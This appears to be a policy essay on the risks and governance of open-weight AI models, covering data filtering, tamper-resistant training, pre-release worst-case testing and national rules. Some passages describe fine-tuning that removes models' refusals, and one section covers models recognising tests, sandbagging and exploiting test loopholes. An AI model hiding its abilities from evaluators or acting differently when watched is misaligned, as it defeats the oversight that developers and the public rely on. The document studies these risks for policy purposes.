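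They may still disagree about an unclear result, and in biology most results so far are unclear. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic killing ten million people is 0.1%, and that an open model multiplies this chance by the factor estimated for success in the laboratory trial. The central estimate of 1.4 would mean 4,000 additional expected deaths a year. The top of the range, 2.62, would mean 16,200 more, and the bottom, 0.74, 2,600 fewer. Brooks could fairly say that such data do not establish any harm. A more cautious person could reply that the most likely figure is thousands of deaths, and that nobody can withdraw the model if that figure turns out to be right. Amodei's statement does not cover what a government should do in this position.

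A default of openness is easier to defend for cyber attacks than for biological ones. Cyber attacks are frequent and most do limited damage, so agencies can count them, notice a rise within weeks, as the NCSC did, and tighten the rules for later releases before the worst attacks happen. A pandemic might come without such warning, because the first clear proof that a model had helped someone cause one would be the pandemic itself. Requiring evidence of biological risk before restricting a model is therefore reasonable only if results from controlled trials and pre-release tests can count as that evidence.

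## Safeguards built into the weights

If a developer could remove a dangerous ability from a model before publishing it, governments would less often have to give up the benefits of open release to avoid its risks. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't remove the ability, because the model keeps the underlying knowledge. Researchers have tried three other methods: leaving hazardous material out of the training data, training a finished model so that later fine-tuning does not easily restore the ability, and concentrating hazardous knowledge in parts of the network that the developer can delete. So far they have had more success with specialised knowledge, such as virology, than with hacking.

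### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data keeps a model from learning about it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data without the documents that a filter had flagged.

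The full filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms typical of papers on dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small language model, trained on expert-labelled examples, then read the rest and decided which to remove, so that harmless articles that mentioned pathogens could pass. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing power as training the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, more than 8% of the total.

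The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of harmless questions that cover knowledge close to what someone would need for a biological weapon. Many of the questions are easy to guess (always choosing the longest answer scores 46%), so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a harder format that kept the filtered models from comparing the options, they scored about as well as chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

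The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still substantially resisted this after 10,000 training steps (small adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, a kind of training that can accidentally undo refusals, did not restore the knowledge.

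In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. It used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the number used to train each model, and took 17 hours on two accelerators. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, because the harmless test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would take more expertise. Nobody yet knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

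### Training a finished model to resist changes

A second family of methods works on models that are already trained, when filtering can no longer help. These methods are meant to make a dangerous ability both unusable and hard to restore.

One method, circuit breaking, trains small additions to the network on harmless and hazardous texts. The developer aims to keep the network's internal values unchanged when the model processes harmless text, and to point them in a completely different direction when it processes hazardous text, so that later layers can't use them. In other methods, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to restore the hazardous ability during training, then adjusts the weights so that the next attempt works less well.

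These methods have a poor record. Their inventors often reported that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested the same defences, the best held for only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Models that lasted longer tended to lose general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason for the gap between the inventors' results and the later tests is that the inventors had trained against a narrow range of attacks, and the other researchers tried different ones. Another is that training a finished model usually suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training restores it.

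O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about dangerous biology, on the theory that falsehoods would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This had no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised a filtered model's score. Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them more resistant to some attacks, including prompts that supply worked examples.

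### Knowledge in parts that can be deleted

A developer that filters its data gives up the knowledge in its own products too, unless it pays for a second training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way round this called GRAM. Most of them work at the research company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic. The method has five steps:

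1. The developer sorts the training text into general material and a few hazardous categories, such as virology and cybersecurity.
2. It adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer of the network for each category.
3. General text trains the general weights. Now and then the developer switches on a random module during this training, so that the model works equally well with modules on or off.
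4. When the model trains on virology text, it makes its predictions with both the general weights and the virology module. The module always learns from the result, while the developer freezes the general weights for some or all of this text.
5. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, and most of what the model learned about virology goes with it.

Each layer adds up the outputs of its parts:

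output = general part + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + …

Each m is 1 if the module is present and 0 if not. With four modules, one training run can produce 2⁴ = 16 models, while filtering would need 16 runs.

The researchers scored each model by the fraction of training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to predict the same text equally well. A score of 0.5 matches the ordinary model halfway through its training. They first tested a tiny model trained on children's stories. On topics whose modules they kept, GRAM averaged 0.95, against 0.96 for separate filtered models. On one deleted topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Neither method removed all ability to predict these stories, presumably because they have a lot in common with other stories.

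In a second test, the researchers trained an 800-million-weight model on general text and code and on four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering did. The two methods also held up about equally well when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, whereas a method that suppresses knowledge after training failed almost completely. But this fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*. GRAM may be just as durable as their filtering, but it has not been tested with that much fine-tuning.

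No developer can label trillions of words perfectly, and a filter leaves any hazardous text it misses in the training data. In GRAM's most promising result, Roland and colleagues took the labels off half the data, and GRAM removed the hazardous subjects much better than filtering did. They had trained on the unlabelled text with every module switched on, and the relevant module absorbed much of the hazardous material.

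The researchers designed GRAM for a company that wants to offer virology to a vetted laboratory but not to the public. It could also suit open release, because a developer could publish the model without the virology module and keep the full version for itself and selected customers, which would reduce the commercial cost of safety. The most sensitive abilities would stay closed, and the developer would still decide which scientists could use them. Dario Amodei's July statement for Anthropic named modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

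Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the work preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude product and is not sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments had five billion weights, while Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. The tests measured how well a model predicts text about a subject, and a model that predicts cybersecurity papers badly might still be able to break into a computer.

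### The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing it, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material mixed into the general data for the middle stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

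It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
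| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The score rose by 47.7 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro and would have risen by 57.2 without the cuts, so they prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Most of the remaining increase probably came from general improvement at reading code, using tools and persisting with long tasks.

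Moonshot announced the two models 99 days apart, and a steady rise of 57.2 points over that time is about 0.58 points a day. At that rate, a cut of 9.5 points sets hacking ability back by about 16 days. This estimate is crude, and the real delay may be longer because the last few tasks on a test are usually the hardest. But if general skill keeps rising, a filter that removes the same number of points each time only delays an open model from reaching a given level.

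The result leaves open whether filtering from the beginning would do more. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so the model presumably kept whatever it had learned about security in K3's pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the first token. Measuring how much the timing matters would require training a large model from scratch without security material, which would be very expensive.

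Moonshot's stated aim is only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's figures, reported by Constantin, the cuts to its hacking ability also lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash to below it, so its marginal risk on this one test was small. But a limit set relative to the frontier permits more dangerous models each time the frontier advances.

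### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small share of its training documents. Someone who has never read about a particular virus can't work out its properties by reasoning alone. Filtering has been less successful at preventing general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data.

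Hacking depends partly on knowledge, but also on skills that any good programmer needs. To fix a flaw, a programmer has to understand how the code goes wrong, and an attacker starts from the same understanding. Casper and colleagues list separating attack from defence as an open problem. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, especially old systems that nobody has reviewed for years. Completely removing a model's ability to find flaws would make it useless for that work, and would remove one of the main benefits that supporters claim for open release.

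Security material is also easier to replace than biology material, because researchers publish software flaws so that others can fix them. A determined group would therefore have less trouble collecting examples for fine-tuning. Moonshot's 81% figure applies to the model before any such fine-tuning.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model can use a fact supplied in its prompt even if it never learned that fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking made a model worse at using the passage, but no defence held against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. This is a large gap because most serious use of AI now involves search tools and long documents.

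O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without help. That may be true of a simple question, but it is less convincing for a long project, where the hard part is knowing which of a thousand papers matters and whether its method will work. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one. They knew of no direct test of this in large models, but one seems feasible. Researchers could give both kinds of model the same tools and the same long, harmless task from a specialised field.

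### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open problems, six of which concern training data and tamper resistance. One is why filtering works in some cases and fails in others. For example, it had little effect when OpenAI researchers tried it on gpt-oss, and developers publish so little about what they remove that outsiders can't tell why. Another is whether larger models need stricter filters, since they may learn more from each document the filter misses. A model might also piece together a dangerous ability from documents that are all harmless. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of an expensive training run, and would then have to start again to fix it.

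It is also unclear how much resistance would be enough. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may cost only tens of dollars on a small model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest models are harder targets. Fine-tuning one takes expertise and a lot of computing power, which puts it beyond most criminals. But one capable group can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. A safeguard that costs $1 million to defeat therefore protects the public only until somebody spends the money and publishes the weights. The framework, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, recommends that developers of open models set their warning levels for dangerous abilities lower than developers of closed ones.

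Three further problems concern partial release, in which the developer tests a model with the public before giving up control. The developer could publish most of the network and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without the developer. But researchers don't know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model, and exchanging data with the servers for every token makes the model slow. The developer could instead tie the model to approved chips, which would require specialised hardware that many users lack. Or it could publish encrypted weights and let the model compute on encrypted inputs, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

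## Testing a model before a release that cannot be undone

The developer of a closed model can test roughly what customers will use, with its trained refusals, filters and account checks in place. That isn't enough for an open-weight model, because users can remove all of these. Testers have to find out what a capable adversary could turn the model into. They also have to allow for tools that don't exist yet, since the weights will still be in circulation when those tools appear. Artex, the framework behind many recent AI-assisted attacks, came out in August 2026, so developers who released models before then could not have tested them with it before release.

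Until recently, developers of open models mostly reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. This reveals little about a copy whose refusals someone has trained away. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a team that did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing power. A pass for the original model therefore doesn't cover the models that people make from it. Testing each of those is hardly practical. Casper and colleagues point out that there are thousands, and that fine-tuning each one to look for hidden abilities would take a lot of computing power, so the developer has to look for the worst case before release.

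### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

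They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer expert questions. In some of this training, gpt-oss had to find errors that OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

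The researchers compared the result with o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology results were:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
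| Long answers about the stages of an attack | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

On the long answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts' score. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. In separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

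The hacking training raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably set off alarms on a live system.

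OpenAI used these results to answer two questions. One was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach that level in either field. The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore published the weights, although Wallace and colleagues accepted that this might add a small amount of dangerous biological ability. (They had not given the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what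 gpt-oss added.)

Outside reviewers had limited influence. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR could only make suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations.

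METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI has not published the scores at which a model would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. This is a serious gap because o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI's threshold was anywhere near expert performance, its conclusion depended heavily on that one test. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' scores, and OpenAI reran the models after correcting it.

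In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged the risk of gpt-oss against a shifting baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight. The criticism about oversight is a little harsh given the work of METR and SecureBio, though neither could have stopped the release. The shifting baseline is a bigger problem, because small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

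Still, OpenAI did more than most developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. Newer models also need new tests. In August 2025, every model OpenAI had evaluated was well below the High capability level for hacking, but a year later the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish.

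### Describing the attacker before the test

OpenAI's conclusion applies only to the kind of attacker its researchers considered. The study did not cover METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to use.

In a paper posted in August 2026, Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker they have in mind in a standard form before they run any tests. Medical researchers similarly register a trial's plan before seeing the results, which makes it harder to adjust the plan to suit the results. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. One of the clearest descriptions, from the start-up Magic, was of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. At least three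 of the policies described no attacker. Two developers could therefore both call a model safe while assuming very different attackers. The big open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, had mostly published no such descriptions.

Zhang's form has six attributes, each with four or five levels, and the paper fills it in for two invented attackers.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal group of five |
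|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run a private copy of a model | Can build tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions |
| Organisation | Works alone | Informal leadership |
| Facilities | Shared university laboratory | Its own purpose-built systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

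The researcher and the criminals call for different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so a test should measure whether the model helps someone with similar training plan and organise a long project. The criminals know less about their targets, so a test should measure whether the model quickly gives them the knowledge they lack. Describing both as "moderately capable" would hide this difference.

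The form is harder to fill in consistently than it looks. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, but the level chosen in the form is for someone who can run a model independently.

Tse and colleagues point out that the person who modifies an open-weight model may not be the person who uses it. A test based on Zhang's graduate researcher should therefore use the most dangerous version that anyone is likely to publish, even though the researcher could not have made it.

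Zhang proposes that developers include these profiles in their safety policies and explain, with each new model, how their tests match them. An independent body would audit the policies and explanations and keep a public register of profiles and results, leaving out dangerous details. This would expose a developer that tested only against weak attackers, but would not alone prevent the model's release.

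### The chance of missing one in forty releases

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules begin to apply. Suppose 10% of the models that developers want to publish are over the threshold. A test catches 80% of those and wrongly fails 10% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Over the threshold | Under the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
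| Fail the test | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Pass the test | 20 | 810 | 830 |

Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are over the threshold, or 2.4%. Any one release is therefore fairly safe. But if developers publish 40 models that have passed, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is over the threshold is:

1 − (1 − 0.024)⁴⁰ ≈ 62%

The test would make the same number of mistakes with closed models, but most would not last as long. Suppose the 40 releases are spread evenly over four years. On average, about one model over the threshold gets through (40 × 0.024 = 0.96). If its developer discovers and fixes the problem after two months, people can misuse a closed model for only those two months, while an open model stays available for the rest of the four years (two years on average) and indefinitely after that.

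A better test that caught 95% of the models over the threshold would cut the chance of at least one mistake in 40 releases to about 22%. But the share of dangerous candidates will probably rise as AI improves. If it rose from 10% to 30%, the chance of at least one mistake would go back up to 61% with the better test, and would be 97% with the original one.

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use many of the same tests. If those tests share a blind spot, several dangerous models may pass close together after a long run of releases without a mistake. This clustering doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it lowers the chance of at least one below 62%.

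The test also wrongly holds back some models that are under the threshold, which make up 90 of the 170 that fail. Developers can test these again and publish them later, though users lose the benefit of the models in the meantime. Since this mistake can be reversed but a release cannot, there is a good argument for a strict first test followed promptly by a second. How strict the test should be also depends on how much harm a model over the threshold would do, since a threshold only marks where extra caution starts.

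### Hidden ability and models that recognise tests

Nobody knows how often tests detect a dangerous model. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". One reason is under-elicitation, the testers' failure to bring out everything the model can do.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools, although other researchers had found that systems in which one agent delegates tasks to others can do better. They also did not put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though a determined attacker might try to.

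Their hacking results show why later tools matter. Many of the failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. Better software around the model could correct some of these faults without changing its weights, so the poor scores may have been due as much to the tools of 2025 as to the model.

Testers can also spend too little. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute showing that models solve more hacking tasks when they can use more tokens. A test on a small budget will therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. Running every test at a criminal group's full budget would be expensive, but for the strongest models it would cost far less than training them.

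A second difficulty is that models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, as Tse and colleagues note. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will seem safer than it is. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous ability. OpenAI's method gives some protection against this because training rewarded the model for succeeding, so deliberate failure would have reduced its reward. That protection is weaker for abilities the training didn't cover, and it doesn't help testers predict how a model will behave when nobody is watching.

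A developer can compare a closed model's test results with later records of real use, but has no such records for private copies of an open model. Outside researchers can examine an open model's published weights for signs that it recognises tests, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

Models can also exploit loopholes in tests. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions to their hacking challenges, because a model that looked up the answers would have seemed more skilled than it was. They saw no cheating. Cheating would have made them too cautious, which is a safer error than the overconfidence that under-elicitation would have caused.

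### Six stages, mostly in the developer's hands

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, builds testing into a longer procedure. It adapts an existing framework for frontier AI in general, and keeps its "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. The procedure has six stages:

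| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | List possible misuse and accidents | Developer |
| Thresholds | Decide how much danger is acceptable | Developer |
| Analysis | Assess the model before training, before release and afterwards | Developer, with outside auditors for the strongest models |
| Evaluation | Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone | Developer |
| Mitigation | Reduce the risks and choose a form of release | Developer, then hosts and companies that build on the model |
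| Governance | Maintain oversight, keep records and report problems | All of these, and regulators where the law requires it |

At the second stage, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might do harm with it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could cope. A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three factors exceeds society's ability to cope. A model that is too dangerous this year might therefore be acceptable in two years, once defences have improved. Tse and colleagues describe this as a holistic judgement and provide no formula, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

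In the analysis stage, developers test what modified versions of the model can do, and repeat the relevant tests if they change its training data, design, tools or form of release. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This approach has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison, because a dangerous model can qualify for lighter tests once closed models are far enough ahead. The red lines offer some protection, since they do not depend on that comparison.

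The zone then determines whether and how developers release the model. In the green zone, they can publish the weights because even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, they release the model in stages, give access only to vetted users, or offer it as a service while they decide whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, they suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to limit the damage, for example by removing copies from hosting sites.

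Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai published the weights after only about two weeks. Epoch AI reported the model's attacks on Firefox more than two months later, so outsiders needed more time than the staged release allowed.

The framework also leaves out loss of control, meaning AI that acts beyond human control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. This choice is debatable because a developer cannot repair a fault in copies it no longer controls. Z.ai also helped write rules that leave the main decisions to developers such as itself, so others have reason to want an outside check.

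### Tiers between open and closed

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access that depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Most models would remain open to everyone. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as only approved researchers can use medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without obtaining the weights. If no form of release were safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

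Government AI safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Developers would assess the risks and run the access schemes, and governments would enforce the rules.

Letting approved users download the weights is the weakest tier, because a single leak turns it into open release. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. A sandbox avoids this problem, but its users depend on whoever runs it and may not be able to change the model in the ways their research requires.

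Özcan and colleagues do not make entirely clear who would assign a model to a tier. Toh and Jain compare three options. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow and tend to use crude measures, such as the computing power used in training. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body such as a national safety institute, which would check the developer's evidence and certify the tier. Internationally, they suggest a standards organisation like the one that publishes the internet's technical rules.

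Their scheme is stricter than the one in *Beyond the Binary*. It places a model in the highest tier that its capability, autonomy, field of use or intended purpose calls for, and bans public download of any model at or near the frontier. The ban would presumably have applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro even if it had passed every safety test.

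## Why rules in one country do not settle the matter

If the United States adopted Toh and Jain's ban on publishing frontier weights, Americans could still download the next Kimi model. Once a developer posts a model's weights on a public site, people in every country can copy them within hours. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. For example, Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release, but anyone can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which did better on Moonshot's own test.

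### When one developer can decide for everyone

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one example, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. All the scientists mean well, but each one's estimate of whether publication would do more good than harm contains some error, and the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the more likely that someone's estimate is badly wrong.

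Suppose each of n developers has a dangerous model and independently has a probability p of releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of releasing the model, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. We can use the same formula to estimate the effect of a national rule. Suppose the rule cuts a developer's chance of releasing the model from 10% to 2%, but binds only developers in countries that adopt it.

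| Developers under the rule | Chance of at least one dangerous release |
|---|---|
| None of the ten | 65% |
| Four, all in one country | 51% |
| Eight, in two countries | 31% |
| All ten | 18% |

One country's rule reduces the overall risk here, but by much less than the 80% it cuts from the risk at each company it binds. The reduction may be even smaller if some developers are more careful than others. Suppose four of five developers each have a 1% chance of releasing the model and the fifth has a 46% chance. The average is still 10%, and the chance of at least one release is 48%. A rule that completely prevented the four careful developers from releasing the model would lower that chance only to 46%.

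The formula overstates the danger if developers share tests and so make the same mistakes. If they all relied on a single test, the chance of a release would be 10% regardless of the number of developers. In a middle case, a flaw in the shared tests has a 5% chance of misleading every developer, and independent errors account for the rest of each developer's 10% chance of error. The chance of at least one release is then about 28% with five developers and 45% with ten.

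The formula also assumes that release would be a mistake. If a model would do more good than harm but most developers are too cautious to publish it, having ten independent developers makes its release more likely. Giving every developer a veto would make it easier to block beneficial releases. If each of five developers independently objected to such a release by mistake 10% of the time, they would block it 41% of the time.

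Even a rule that stops only the leading developer can give defenders some extra months before a rival catches up.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and chose not to. A developer that thinks its model is safe, but sees several competent rivals holding back similar ones, should ask whether those rivals know something it doesn't. This requires no new law. But rivals may hold models back for commercial reasons, as Meta and Alibaba seem to do, so their restraint is weak evidence of danger unless they publish their reasons.

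### American export rules, tests and state laws

The United States came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. Caixin Global (2025) notes that it also covered weights that developers elsewhere had trained on American chips. The rule exempted open models because officials thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the threats. A developer that needed a licence to sell its weights to a company in China could therefore have published them for anyone to download without one.

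The department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which it never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) completed the formal rescission that November. The rescission removed both the exemption for published weights and the licence requirement, so it did not bring those weights under control. American export regulations have also long excluded most published software and technology.

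The November rule instead restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This fits the argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one such chokepoint because a developer needs it before there are any weights to publish.

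Congress could try to stop American developers from publishing weights, but the law might not survive in court. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument or an explanation. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but even so recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Such protections usually include a short deadline for the official decision and quick review by a judge.

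Even a lawful restriction might achieve little. An article in Just Security, a website on law and national security, argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably shift worldwide adoption to Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. This is plausible because the strongest open models are already Chinese. But the second argument is weaker for a model well ahead of anything China has published, since users would have no equal substitute until a Chinese developer caught up.

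Federal testing has a similar gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. CAISI, the federal testing centre, can evaluate a Chinese open model as readily as an American one, but it has no authority over when Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models, but argues that any programme the administration creates to assess and reduce AI risks should include them. On this view, publishing the weights is a business decision that shouldn't exempt a developer from making its model acceptably safe.

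Three US states have their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

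These laws can improve the behaviour of companies such as Meta and Amazon, which publish weights and have substantial assets in the United States. They are less useful after a release, because a developer can report only the incidents it hears about. A state would also struggle to fine a Chinese developer with no US staff or property.

### Europe's duties for the largest open models

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties. It exempts many open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is:

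operations ≈ 6 × weights in use per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would cross the European threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot trained K2, K3's much smaller predecessor, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 probably exceeds the threshold.

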